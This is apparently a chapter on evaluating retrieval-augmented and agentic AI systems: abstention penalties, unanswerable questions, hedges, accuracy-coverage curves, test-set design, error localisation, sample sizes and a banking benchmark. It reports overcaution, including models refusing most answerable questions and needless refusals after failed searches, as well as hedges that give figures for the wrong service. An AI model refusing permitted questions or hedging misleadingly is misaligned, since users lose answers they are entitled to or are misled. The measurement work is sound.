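With *k* = 3, GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −56 points per 100 SimpleQA questions and o4-mini would score −201. A model that declined every question would beat both. This is intended, since even GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on only 46% of the questions it attempted, far below the 75% needed to break even. GPT-5-thinking-mini ranks ahead of o4-mini at any penalty above about 0.04, so the choice of *k* has very little effect on their order.

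In other comparisons the choice of *k* matters more, and it is a judgement about harm. Setting *k* to 3 assumes that a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be reasonable for the boiler question, but it is too low for a transfer plan that could lead to a tenant losing their home. An evaluator can give each question its own *k*.

The rule also treats declining as harmless. For the tenant who smells gas, "I cannot answer that" is a dangerous reply unless the agent also passes the case to a person. A later section analyzes the drawbacks of doing so.

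### Writing questions that the corpus cannot answer

To test abstention, an evaluator needs questions that the agent should not answer. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) presents UAEval4RAG, a framework that generates such questions for any corpus. It covers six types: requests that lack essential details, rest on a false assumption, make no sense, call for a format the system cannot handle (such as a photo), are unsafe, or have no answer in the corpus.

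For the last type, the framework extracts key phrases from the corpus, collects recent news articles about them, and has a language model write a question from each article. It then searches the corpus with that question and checks that none of the retrieved chunks contains the answer. Like the agent under test, this search can miss the right chunk, in which case the framework will label an answerable question as unanswerable. Three of the researchers reviewed samples of 100 requests covering all the types and judged that 92% fitted their category.

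A grader model then checks whether each response is acceptable for the type of request. For example, asking for clarification is acceptable when details are missing, but a request for a photo needs a plain statement that the system cannot provide one.

Results varied widely by type of request. On a corpus built for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-4o responded acceptably to 81% of requests with a false assumption and 81% of those outside the corpus, but only 17% of those with missing details, such as "Is a pet allowed?" with no place given. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 94%, 95% and 30%. An average over all six types would hide both models' low scores on requests with missing details.

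Peng and colleagues also tried stricter prompts. On TriviaQA, one prompt raised acceptable responses from 53.2% to 84.3% without reducing correct answers on the answerable questions. Another raised acceptable responses to 83.0%, but correct answers fell from 88.0% to 74.8%. On MuSiQue, whose questions need several documents, the second prompt cut correct answers from 49.0% to 16.0%.

The framework's joint score weights correct answers at 0.7 and acceptable responses at 0.3. On TriviaQA, the original prompt scored 77.6% and the second strict prompt 77.3%, although the original prompt answered almost every answerable question and the strict one left a fifth of them unanswered. A team should therefore look at both parts of the score before choosing between prompts.

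UAEval4RAG generates each out-of-corpus question from a single article, so it does not test whether an agent notices that one of several necessary pieces of evidence is missing. *Investigating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (2025) provides 3,048 unanswerable questions that require several pieces of evidence.

### Damaging the evidence

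Another method starts with questions that models can answer and introduces flaws into the evidence or the wording. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) uses six kinds of flaw: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, and a request for an opinion or prediction that the facts cannot settle. Each kind has three levels of severity. The mildest leaves the question answerable, so a model that refuses to answer at that level is too cautious.

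When the evidence was a single document, the best model correctly refused 73.0% of the questions it should have refused. With several documents, the best result was 47.4%. These figures understate how often the models declined, because a refusal counted only if the model also gave the right reason. The reason matters in practice because staff need to write a document if the archive has no rule on the subject, but remove one if two policies disagree. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

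GPT-4o's results on single documents show why a test of abstention must also include answerable questions. It missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, which would have looked excellent on its own. But it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Across models, the two kinds of error had a correlation of −0.78, so models that missed fewer refusals tended to refuse more questions they should have answered.

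Models can find it harder to abstain when evidence is wrong than when it is missing. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three small models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, telling them to abstain if the context lacked enough information. When Setiawan removed the gold passages, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. Setiawan then edited one gold passage to support a wrong answer and placed it among four passages that contained no answer. The models answered 41.6% of the time, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted wrong answer.

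Whether this counts as a failure to abstain is debatable, because the edited passage is sufficient context in Joren and colleagues' sense and nothing else in the prompt contradicts it. A model could only compare it with what it learned in training. Setiawan tried this by making the models abstain whenever their answers with and without documents disagreed. They then answered only 13.3% of the misleading questions, but the share of questions with sound evidence that they answered fell from 79.3% to 33.4%. For the housing association, whose rules were probably not in the model's training data, removing the old notice policy would be a better solution.

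### Removing the gold documents

An evaluator can also delete the gold passages from the corpus and let the agent search for them. This tests the whole agent, including its decision to stop searching. In *Rethinking Agentic RAG*, Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026) did this for 400 questions from each of three benchmarks and compared two agents. The hybrid agent wrote ordinary phrases for a search that combined exact terms with embeddings. The logical agent wrote queries with AND, OR, NOT and exact phrases.

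| Benchmark | Search | Declined | Wrong answer | Right answer anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Hybrid | 91.3% | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Logical | 94.3% | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| HotpotQA | Hybrid | 66.0% | 16.0% | 18.0% |
| HotpotQA | Logical | 73.3% | 11.0% | 15.8% |
| MuSiQue | Hybrid | 72.8% | 17.5% | 9.8% |
| MuSiQue | Logical | 80.8% | 11.0% | 8.3% |

Zeng and colleagues suggest that failure is easier to notice with a logical search, which returns nothing if no document contains the required terms, whereas an embedding search always returns the nearest passages, however unhelpful. This is plausible, but they do not report how often each agent declined when the gold passages were still there, so the logical agent may simply decline more often in general.

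The last column gives the "gold leak rate". On HotpotQA, more than half of the answers the agents gave were right, even with the labelled documents deleted. The model may have remembered the fact, or another passage in the corpus may have stated it. In the second case the question was still answerable, and the agent deserved credit for finding the passage. Deleting the labelled documents makes a question unanswerable only if every document that supports the answer was labelled.

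### Replies that decline and then answer anyway

When asked for the 2024 budget of a bus service in the Korean city of Cheongju, one agent replied that the documents did not give the figure, then described the city's general bus subsidies for 2019 and 2020. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) call such a reply a hedge and count it separately from refusals and answers.

MARO is their system for answering questions from 245 Korean policy reports. It plans the search, drafts candidate answers, combines them and checks the result. They compared it with a basic RAG system that searches once and has instructions to decline if the retrieved text lacks the answer. The test had 90 answerable questions and 10 unanswerable ones. These are the counts from the first of three runs:

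| System | Unanswerable: refused / hedged / answered | Answerable: refused / hedged / answered |
|---|---|---|
| Basic RAG | 10 / 0 / 0 | 18 / 0 / 72 |
| MARO | 0 / 9 / 1 | 0 / 1 / 89 |
| MARO with a refusal guard | 7 / 3 / 0 | 11 / 1 / 78 |

The guard replaces an answer with a refusal if a checker finds that the sources support fewer than half of its claims.

A yes-or-no measure of abstention would describe MARO badly, because it handled nine of the ten unanswerable questions well if hedges count as refusals but none if they count as answers. Khoeurn and colleagues' grader model matched human judgments of refusals in only 45 of 80 cases. A simple rule based on set phrases and reply length matched them in 67, although nobody checked how well it separated hedges from answers.

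Some hedges help the user. If the agent finds three of the four transfer documents, the tenant is better off with the steps in them and a clear warning that the panel's rules are missing than with a bare refusal. The Cheongju reply is worse because it gives figures for a different service and different years, which a hurried reader might mistake for the answer. A rubric can separate the two by scoring whether the extra information answers part of the question and whether the reply clearly states what is missing.

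The basic system's 18 needless refusals had more than one cause. In eight cases, its search had returned at least one gold passage, and in one of those it had returned all of them. In the other ten, the search had found none, so a prompt that made the system less likely to refuse would probably have turned some of those refusals into wrong answers.

Which system is better depends on how often people ask unanswerable questions. Suppose that every hedge on an unanswerable question is a failure, that a needless refusal is equally bad, and that other errors can be ignored. The basic system fails on 20% of answerable questions, and MARO fails on all the unanswerable ones. If a share *u* of questions is unanswerable, the two fail equally often when

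$$0.2(1-u) = u, \qquad u = \frac{1}{6}$$

MARO does better below one in six, and the basic system does better above it. The one-in-six figure is rough because the test had only ten unanswerable questions.

### Three commercial systems under a penalty

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) applies the penalty rule to retrieval products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai. Its three authors disclose that they work for CustomGPT.ai. They gave each product the same 1,000 web documents, one for each of 1,000 short factual questions, and asked every question three times. Three grader models from different families marked the answers without being shown which product had produced them.

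For 18 questions, the collected document turned out not to contain the answer. The researchers kept these as "canaries", questions that a system relying on its documents should decline to answer. They set *k* to 4, so answering improves the expected score only when the system's chance of being right is above 80%. They counted any answer to a canary as wrong, even if it was factually correct.

| System | Declined | Right when it answered | Right overall | Canaries answered | Score, *k* = 4 |
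|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 98.0% | 94.8% | 22.2% | 0.862 |
| Google Gemini | 0.2% | 97.0% | 96.8% | 98.1% | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 11.1% | 97.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 0.767 |

All three models were right 97 to 98% of the time when they answered, but they differed far more in when they declined. Gemini had the highest plain accuracy because it answered almost everything, including 53 of the 54 canary trials. It was right on 33 of those 53 (62%), compared with 97% of all its answers. Answers without evidence were therefore much more likely to be wrong, even on public facts that a model might remember.

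OpenAI's product and CustomGPT.ai's perform similarly on the canaries, and 18 questions are too few to make the difference meaningful. They differ on the answerable questions, where CustomGPT.ai needlessly declined 289 times, or about 10% of the time, while the published rates imply about 2% for OpenAI. In 258 of those cases, CustomGPT.ai's search had returned no citations, so most of its needless refusals probably began with a failed search.

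Deliberate favouritism is less likely because the product from Do Rosario and colleagues' employer had the lowest score at *k* = 4, although its difference from Gemini could be chance. Only the other two products were explicitly instructed to decline when the documents lacked the answer. Do Rosario and colleagues discovered this after the test and point out that it put their own product at a disadvantage on caution.

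In their results, CustomGPT.ai overtakes Gemini at *k* = 9, by 0.645 to 0.588, only because factually right answers to canaries count as wrong. If they counted as right, Gemini would lead by about 0.70 to 0.67. Counting them as wrong suits a private archive, but on public facts an evaluator should report the score both ways.

### Plotting accuracy against the share answered

A single abstention rate describes one setting of a system that could be more or less cautious. To see the whole range, an evaluator needs a confidence score for each answer. The system answers only the questions above some threshold, and the evaluator moves the threshold and records two figures each time:

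$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{questions answered}}{\text{all questions}} \qquad\qquad \text{selective accuracy} = \frac{\text{right answers}}{\text{questions answered}}$$

With coverage on the horizontal axis and selective accuracy on the vertical one, the points form the accuracy-coverage curve. Suppose the housing association sorts 100 answers from most to least confident and lowers the threshold 20 answers at a time:

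| Coverage | Right among the 20 added | Selective accuracy | Score, *k* = 1 | Score, *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 40% | 19 | 98% | 38 | 36 |
| 60% | 17 | 93% | 52 | **44** |
| 80% | 13 | 86% | **58** | 36 |
| 100% | 7 | 76% | 52 | 4 |

With *k* = 3, answering 60% of the questions gives the highest score of these settings. At 80% coverage, the agent is still right 86% of the time, well above the 75% threshold, but its score is lower because the threshold applies to each added answer, not to the average, and only 13 of the last 20 answers were right. A team that aimed for 75% accuracy overall would have answered every question and lost almost all of its points.

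The curve falls steeply like this only if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the scores were unrelated to correctness, selective accuracy would stay near 76% however many questions the system declined. Models' own confidence ratings are often too coarse to help, because a threshold cannot separate answers with the same rating. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed and colleagues found that more than 73% of responses carried the highest confidence rating, although only 40 to 69% were right.

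Joren and colleagues improved the ordering of answers by combining a model's confidence with a label for whether its context was sufficient. On HotpotQA, this raised selective accuracy by more than 5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro at around 70% coverage, and by more than 10 points for the smaller Gemma 27B at the lowest coverage. Gemma did not improve on MuSiQue, where it was right only 18.4% of the time.

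A commercial product without an adjustable threshold gives only one point on the graph, but that can still be enough to settle a comparison. In Do Rosario and colleagues' test, OpenAI's product answered 96.7% of the questions and was right on 98.0% of those, while CustomGPT.ai's answered 88.9% and was right on 97.5%. OpenAI's product did better on both measures, so CustomGPT.ai's declined more questions without being more accurate on the ones it answered.

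Unanswerable questions change the shape of the curve. If a tenth of the questions have no answer in the archive and any answer to them counts as wrong, even a perfect agent can reach only 90% accuracy at full coverage, and it does best by answering only the other 90% of the questions. The association should therefore also plot the answerable questions separately, so that readers don't mistake a drop in accuracy caused by gaps in the archive for a fault in the agent.

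## Building the test set and locating the failure

A score measures an agent's performance only on the questions in the test. If the housing association tests mostly lookups like the boiler question, a high average will be weak evidence that the agent handles transfer plans well. When the score is low, the association also needs to know whether the search failed or the model misused good evidence.

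### Where the questions come from

The best test questions are ones people have already asked. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) used the logs of two assistants at the software company Pega. For one of them, an expert removed irrelevant questions and corrected the assistant's answers, which left 94 questions with reference answers. Correcting an answer is quicker than writing one, but the reference may keep the assistant's wording and omissions. Filtering is also risky, because a question whose answer isn't in the archive may look irrelevant and be removed, even though tenants will keep asking it.

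A new agent has no logs to draw test questions from. For a faculty chatbot in Warsaw, Kucia and Gawlik (2026, *Beyond Benchmark Scores*) collected 322 questions by surveying 89 students about what they had recently needed to know. They compared these with 1,851 questions that Google's Gemini Notebook had generated from the faculty's documents.

| | Generated questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
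| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Different sources needed | 165 | 53 |
| No single fixed source has the answer | 0% | 49% |
| Hit rate@5, dense search | 84.9% | 54.5% |
| Hit rate@5, dense search with BM25 | 89.6% | 52.7% |

The students' hit rates cover only the 165 questions that had a source. Adding BM25 looked worthwhile on the generated questions, but on the students' questions it took 1.7 times as long per query and found the right source three fewer times. Three questions are too few to show that BM25 does harm, but it showed no benefit. The students also asked about the same few pages so often that a program returning the five most requested pages every time would have scored 54.5%, as high as the best search tool.

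Experts can add questions that are rare in logs but dangerous to get wrong, such as the one about the gas leak. However, they know the archive's vocabulary, so the answers to their questions may be unusually easy to retrieve. It helps if they write from a tenant's situation, without a policy open.

Generated questions take little effort to produce, but they are more reliable for comparing retrieval settings than for comparing language models. Van Elburg and his co-authors had GPT-4o write 100 questions for each of four document collections, then checked whether these questions ranked systems in the same order as human questions did. The two rankings mostly agreed when the systems differed in their retrieval settings, of which there were four, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.84 on one measure of word overlap and 0.67 on another. When the study compared five language models, the rankings often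 disagreed and were sometimes reversed, perhaps because the style of the generated answers favoured certain models. A team could therefore use generated questions to decide how many passages to retrieve, but should use human questions to choose its language model.

The mix of question types also needs planning. If 5% of real questions are emergencies, a random sample of 100 will contain about five, too few to measure accuracy reliably. The association can include more of them, score each type separately, and weight the scores by how common the types are. If accuracy is 90% on lookups, 40% on plans and 60% on emergencies, and these types make up 70%, 25% and 5% of real questions, overall accuracy is 76%. The separate scores matter more than this average, because they show that the agent gets most plans wrong.

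### Generating questions that need several documents

A model that sees one document at a time will write lookups. Brehme and Jatowt (2026), in *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD*, generate harder questions from the agent's own vector database, which stores the embeddings of its chunks. TRIAD works in five steps:

1. It picks a chunk and searches the database for similar ones.
2. A language model looks for a topic that connects them. If there is none, TRIAD tries other chunks.
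3. The model writes a question of a requested type, with an answer that draws on all the chosen chunks.
4. Another model checks the answer and tests whether any single chunk would be enough. It sends a faulty question back with feedback, and TRIAD discards the question after a second failure.
5. A third model labels which other similar chunks are relevant.

Brehme and Jatowt ran TRIAD on the Wikipedia passages behind HotpotQA and MuSiQue and obtained 959 questions from 1,200 attempts. They checked 200 of the questions by hand. The answers were correct for 92% of the HotpotQA sample and 98% of the MuSiQue sample, but 9% and 15% of the questions, respectively, did not need several passages. Staff would still have to read the questions before relying on them.

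TRIAD has three main types of question. A comparison question compares two named things, and an intersection question asks what several things have in common. A composition question is meant to need the result of one search to write the next, as the transfer question does. In the tests, though, a single search found on average about 79% of the gold passages for composition questions, almost the same share as for intersections, so the composition label does not prove that a question needs a second search.

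The likely reason is that TRIAD chose the passages for their similarity, so a search for one tends to return the others. This makes the questions easy for any retriever that resembles the one used to write them. TRIAD used an embedding model called BGE small. With the same model searching, recall@5 on the HotpotQA passages was 91.0% for the generated questions and 19.4% for the original ones. On the MuSiQue passages, Brehme and Jatowt's results for four embedding models were:

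| Embedding model | Recall@5, original questions | Recall@5, generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 10.5% | 24.7% |
| BGE small (also used for generation) | 54.1% | 93.1% |
| Google Embedding-001 | 62.9% | 94.6% |
| Google Embedding-002 | 77.2% | 96.7% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, which Brehme and Jatowt take as a sign that the generation step did not determine the results. The matching order is fair evidence that BGE small had no special advantage over other embedding models. But all four models search by embedding similarity, and the test included neither BM25 nor an agent that searches repeatedly, the systems most likely to be put at a disadvantage. The generated questions also shrink the gap between BGE small and the best model from 23 points to less than 4, so a team could easily miss a real improvement.

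One way to avoid this is to link documents by what they mention, not by how similar they are. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) do this for a simulated shop in *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources*. They start with a question about the average product rating of a seller named Robert A., then replace his name with a description of a product he advertised. The agent must identify him from one source before looking up his rating in another. The housing association could likewise replace "the allocations panel" with "whoever decides on transfers".

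### Freezing the corpus and keeping answers current

If staff edit the archive between two tests, nobody can tell whether a change in the results came from the agent or the documents. A test set therefore needs a dated copy of the corpus, as *BrowseComp-Plus* has, along with the settings used to chunk and index it. Each reference answer should cite the passage it depends on, so that if a notice period changes from 24 to 48 hours, for example, staff can find every question the change affects.

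*RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) automates updates to the test set. A language model extracts facts from the documents, each stating how two things are related. A program follows the links between these facts to build questions, and another model filters out the unclear or incorrect ones. This produced 48,322 questions on finance, economics and public policy, and the program can run again when the documents change. A new batch may be easier or harder than the old one, so two agents' scores are comparable only if both agents answer the same batch.

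Some questions don't test retrieval because the model learned the answers in training. *RARE* first has each model answer without documents. If the model answers correctly, it should stay correct whatever it retrieves. If it doesn't, it should answer only when the documents contain the answer. The first rule suits general facts better than a housing archive, where a model that learned in training that landlords give 24 hours' notice should change its answer if the current policy it retrieves sets a different period.

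Deleting every question that one model can answer unaided would be unfair to that model, since it would lose easy marks that other models keep. Leaving these questions in and reporting them separately is better.

### Running every question three ways

To locate failures, an evaluator can run each question in three arms. In the no-retrieval arm, the model answers without documents. In the normal arm, the system runs as it will for users. In the gold-document arm, the evaluator gives the model the gold documents directly, so retrieval errors cannot affect the answer.

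Suppose the association runs 100 questions. For each one, it also checks whether the normal system retrieved all the gold documents:

| Evidence retrieved | Questions | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70 | 56 | 14 | 80% |
| Incomplete | 30 | 6 | 24 | 20% |
| **All** | **100** | **62** | **38** | **62%** |

In the gold-document arm, the same model answers 82 questions correctly, so perfect search could add about 20 points (82 − 62). The model loses the other 18 points in how it uses the evidence, which no search tool can fix.

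The 20 points are approximate, partly because the gold-document arm removes distracting passages as well as supplying missing ones. A real search with perfect recall would still return the inspection timetable alongside the gas emergency page. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) uses a more realistic version, giving the model every gold article mixed with 20 others. The association could also add the missing gold documents to the normal search results, changing nothing else.

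The figure is also a net change. Supplying the gold documents might fix 23 answers and spoil 3 that were right before. Those 3 errors may be due to chance, or the normal search may have found a useful document that nobody had labelled.

Some of the remaining 18 points may come from a wrong reference answer, an incomplete set of gold documents or a harsh grader, and others may need only a clearer instruction, so they shouldn't all be counted as failures of reasoning either. In *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), a test on unusual medical cases, models still made many errors when they received the right case report. For four of the models, including GPT-5.2, more than 40% of the errors came from adding treatments beyond the one in the report.

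The six right answers without complete evidence have several possible explanations:

- The model learned the fact in training.
- An unlabelled document contained the missing information.
- The gold set included a document that was useful but not necessary.
- The model guessed, which works half the time on yes-or-no questions.
- The grader passed a wrong answer.

The no-retrieval arm helps separate these. If the model also gets four of the six right without documents, it probably knew or guessed those four. Someone has to read the trajectories of the other two.

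The 60-point gap between the accuracies of 80% and 20% may overstate the benefit of complete evidence, because the questions on which search fails could be harder. The evaluator can check this by measuring the gold-document arm's accuracy on those 30 questions alone.

### The three arms on company records

Zheng, Wu and Liu (2026) used all three arms in *ENTLORE*, a benchmark of 907 questions about 2,341 anonymised company documents. Some questions have an answer stated in one document, and others have an answer that combines facts stated in several. The hardest questions are about a relation that no document states. For example, one report mentions that an engineer worked on a module, and others show that the module belongs to a project, but none connects the engineer to the project. The table gives average accuracy over eight models.

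| | Stated in one document | Stated across several | Not stated anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.6% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| Agent with dense search | 48.5% | 35.6% | 13.5% |
| Gold documents | 87.4% | 93.8% | 69.6% |
| **Possible gain from search** | **38.9 points** | **58.2 points** | **56.1 points** |
| **Still wrong with gold documents** | **12.6%** | **6.2%** | **30.4%** |

Models cannot have memorised renamed people and projects, so the 7.9% is probably guesswork. Almost all the possible improvement on questions that combine stated facts would come from better search, but for unstated relations, nearly a third of the answers are wrong even with perfect search.

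A single BM25 search followed by one answer scored 34.0% on the hardest questions, while the agent scored 13.5%. Limits on steps, tokens and time may explain part of the gap, because the agent was marked wrong if it ran out of any of them before submitting an answer.

### Accuracy with and without complete evidence

Jonah and colleagues used the split by evidence to find out why an addition to a RAG system helps. They built a graph linking the people, places and terms in each corpus and used it in two ways. The first added facts from the graph to the prompt, but only facts from sources the search had already found. The second used the graph during the search to add up to two passages from linked sources.

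On the HotpotQA questions in which one article leads to another, adding facts from a graph to the prompt raised average accuracy across four models by only 2 points. Using the same graph during the search raised the share of questions with complete evidence from 22% to 46%, and accuracy from 48.5% to 65.5%. On questions that name both articles, the basic search already found complete evidence 86% of the time, and the graph added 1 point. If the extra text had helped for some reason other than completing the evidence, accuracy should have risen on both kinds of question.

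They also split the basic system's accuracy by whether its evidence was complete:

| Questions | Accuracy, complete evidence | Accuracy, incomplete evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific pages (PubLayNet) | 56.5% | 0% |
| Across computer science papers (SPIQA) | 84.7% | 58.4% |
| HotpotQA, one article leads to another | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| HotpotQA, comparison of two articles | 95.3% | 71.4% |

Jonah and colleagues suggest that models know more about Wikipedia and well-known papers than about obscure scientific pages, so raw accuracy overstates how much retrieval helps on the famous material. That is plausible, but the zero on PubLayNet is weak evidence for it because the search missed the right page for only three of the 30 questions, which leaves 12 answers from four models.

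The split can also mislead when the search improves. With the graph, accuracy on HotpotQA questions with complete evidence fell from 97.7% to 91.3%, although overall accuracy rose. Harder questions had moved into the "complete" group and lowered its average.

The same study tested questions about figures. When the answer appeared only in the image, text-only systems got none of 35 right, and systems that could process images got two to four. When Jonah and colleagues wrote questions from the captions instead, text-only systems scored 14 to 20%, because most of the answers were in the captions. A test of whether an agent can read charts has to exclude questions whose answers the agent could find in the text.

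### How many questions a comparison needs

A score of 62% on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100), or 4.9 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 52% to 72%, which is too wide to detect a small improvement.

Comparing two agents on the same questions usually gives a more precise result, because both tend to find the same ones hard. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working with the difference on each question. Write *d<sub>i</sub>* for the new agent's score on question *i* minus the old agent's. Then

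$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(d)}{n}}$$

Suppose the new agent corrects 15 of the old agent's wrong answers but gets 10 questions wrong that the old agent got right. It gains 5 points with a standard error of 5.0, so the interval runs from about −5 to +15, and the new agent may well be worse.

A bootstrap gives a similar interval without the formula. A program draws 100 questions at random from the 100, allowing repeats, and keeps both agents' scores for each question together. It calculates the difference between the agents, repeats the process 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Miller considers this unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, but it is useful for more complicated scores, such as a harmonic mean.

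To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *δ*, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the number of questions should be about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\text{Var}(d)}{\delta^2}$$

The variance is unknown before the test, but Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a rule of thumb across many benchmarks and pairs of models. It is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy of one of the systems. For an accuracy of 62% and a difference of five points,

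$$n \approx \frac{7.84 \times 0.62 \times 0.38}{0.05^2} \approx 740$$

If the agents answered different questions, each would need about twice as many. With 100 shared questions, the association could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more.

Agents also vary from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trajectories on a set of programming tasks. The same agent's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Minimizing random sampling did not remove the variation.

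Averaging several runs of each question reduces this part of the noise, which Wang found is typically the larger part. If it makes up two-thirds of the variance, five runs per question would cut the number of questions needed from 740 to about 350. More runs could not cut it below about 250, because the choice of questions also adds variance. An average over runs also differs from pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, which the next section covers.

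Five runs of 100 questions do not count as 500 independent questions, and questions about the same document are not fully independent either. Miller calculated that accounting for such groups can triple the standard error. A bootstrap should therefore resample whole documents, with all their questions. A team that tries many versions of its agent needs a further correction, because one will eventually look better by luck. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies such corrections across every pair of systems compared.

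### What an agent loop gains and costs

A more accurate agent may still be too slow or expensive, so the test should record the tokens and time that each question takes. It should report the time for the slowest 5% of questions as well as the average, because an average can hide a few very long searches among many quick ones.

In *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026) compared an agent with a fixed pipeline. The pipeline decided whether a query needed a search, rewrote the query, searched, and reranked the results. The agent had search as its only tool and took at most three turns.

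| Test | Fixed pipeline | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding when to search, finance (F1) | 95.7 | 98.8 |
| Deciding when to search, fact-checking (F1) | 87.9 | 64.6 |
| Search results after rewriting the query (nDCG@10) | 52.8 | 55.6 |
| Search results after reranking or searching again (nDCG@10) | 49.5 | 43.9 |
| Finance answers judged right, largest model | 95.5% | 91.8% |

On average, the agent used 3.3 times as many input tokens and 1.9 times as many output tokens, and took 1.5 times as long.

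The agent's advantage in rewriting queries came mostly from one dataset of general questions. It searched again only about 10% of the time, and when it did, roughly half of the documents were the same as before. A reranker helped more. In fact-checking, Ferrazzi and colleagues report that the agent's recall was 49.3%, which means it skipped the search for about half of the claims it should have looked up. This is evidence against their explanation for its low score, which is that it searched when it should not have.

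The finance test had 648 questions, so by Wang's rule the margin of error on the difference in correct answers is about two points. The pipeline's 3.7-point lead is therefore probably not due to the choice of questions. But a single grader model marked the answers, and on the study's other set of answers it agreed with people only 65% of the time.

The agent also had little chance to benefit from its freedom, because the questions had between 1.2 and 2.6 relevant documents on average, and few would have required it to read one document before it could search for the next. The results are a good reason to answer the boiler question with a fixed pipeline, but they do not establish how to handle the transfer question.

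The association has to weigh the cost of the agent against the cost of its mistakes. Suppose the pipeline costs 1p per question and gets 40% of transfer plans right, while the agent costs 3p and gets 70% right. The pipeline is cheaper per correct plan, at 2.5p against 4.3p. But if a housing officer has to spend half an hour fixing each wrong plan, the extra 2p per question is easily worth paying.

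## Scoring the result of a whole task: the τ-Knowledge banking benchmark

So far the housing association's agent has only answered questions. Suppose the association now also lets it record a repayment plan, book an inspection and submit an application to the panel. An evaluator can then use outcome scoring, which means checking whether the right records are in the tenancy database after the conversation, whatever the agent wrote to the tenant.

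*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) scores the results of whole tasks in a simulated bank. Its benchmark, τ-Banking, extends τ-bench, a family of tests from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. The older tests simulate an airline, a shop and a phone company, and they give the agent the rules and almost all its tools at the start. In τ-Banking, the agent has to search for most of them.

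### How one task works

The invented bank has 698 documents covering fees, interest rates and internal procedures, totaling about 195,000 tokens. On average, a task needs 18.6 of these documents and 9.5 tool calls, and the longest of the 97 tasks needs 33 calls.

The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, under names such as "freeze_debit_card_3892". The agent cannot guess the digits, so it has to find the document that names the tool before it can freeze a card. A failed search therefore leaves the database in the wrong state.

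A second language model plays the customer. Its script gives it an identity, a goal and rules about what to reveal and when. Shi and colleagues publish one conversation about a lost wallet, which goes roughly like this:

1. The customer has lost a wallet with two debit cards in it. The agent searches for the card procedures and suggests freezing both cards, since the wallet may turn up.
2. The customer gives an email address, a date of birth and a phone number. The agent checks them, logs the verification, unlocks the tools it needs and freezes the cards.
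3. The agent sees a credit card on the customer's record and asks whether that was in the wallet too. It was, so the agent searches again and orders a replacement.
4. The customer gives up on the wallet and wants new debit cards. Another search shows that one of the two accounts has a 48-hour wait between closing a card and ordering the next. The agent closes both cards but orders only one replacement.
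5. The new card arrives, and the agent activates it.

An agent that missed the waiting period and ordered both cards would leave behind an order that the bank's rules forbid, even if its messages were helpful.

The grader compares the final database with a target state. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a separate implementation of the benchmark, builds the target by replaying the task's required actions. It scores a minority of tasks by checking the actions themselves. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) counts only one task out of 97 that needs a grader model, so the biases of such models have little effect on the scores.

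Outcome scoring also lets the agent choose how it reaches the result. In another task, a customer wants to close two accounts and open two others. The bank won't open a business account for anyone with a closed account, and it opens a new savings account only for customers who have an account at least 14 days old. The agent therefore has to open the new accounts before it closes the old ones. Under these rules, it can open the two in either order, and the final state is the same. A grader that compared the agent's steps with one reference sequence would reject one of the two orders.

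### The results of March 2026

Shi and colleagues ran every task four times. The table gives the share of successful runs for four of their agents, all with high reasoning effort.

| Agent | No documents | Whole corpus in the prompt | Best search method | Gold documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.0% | 11.9% | 25.5% | 32.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.3% | Did not fit | 24.7% | 39.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.3% | 8.8% | 20.6% | 36.3% |
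| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.8% | 11.1% | 15.7% | 33.2% |

For all four, the best search method was a terminal, where the agent searches the documents as files using commands such as grep, which finds exact text.

The bank is invented, so the models could not have learned its rules in training, and they almost always failed without documents. Two of the tasks check that the agent does not make up information the bank lacks, and an agent without documents can pass those.

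GPT-5.2 succeeded less than half as often with the whole corpus in its prompt as it did by searching, even though including the whole corpus guarantees perfect recall. The documents it didn't need evidently made the task harder.

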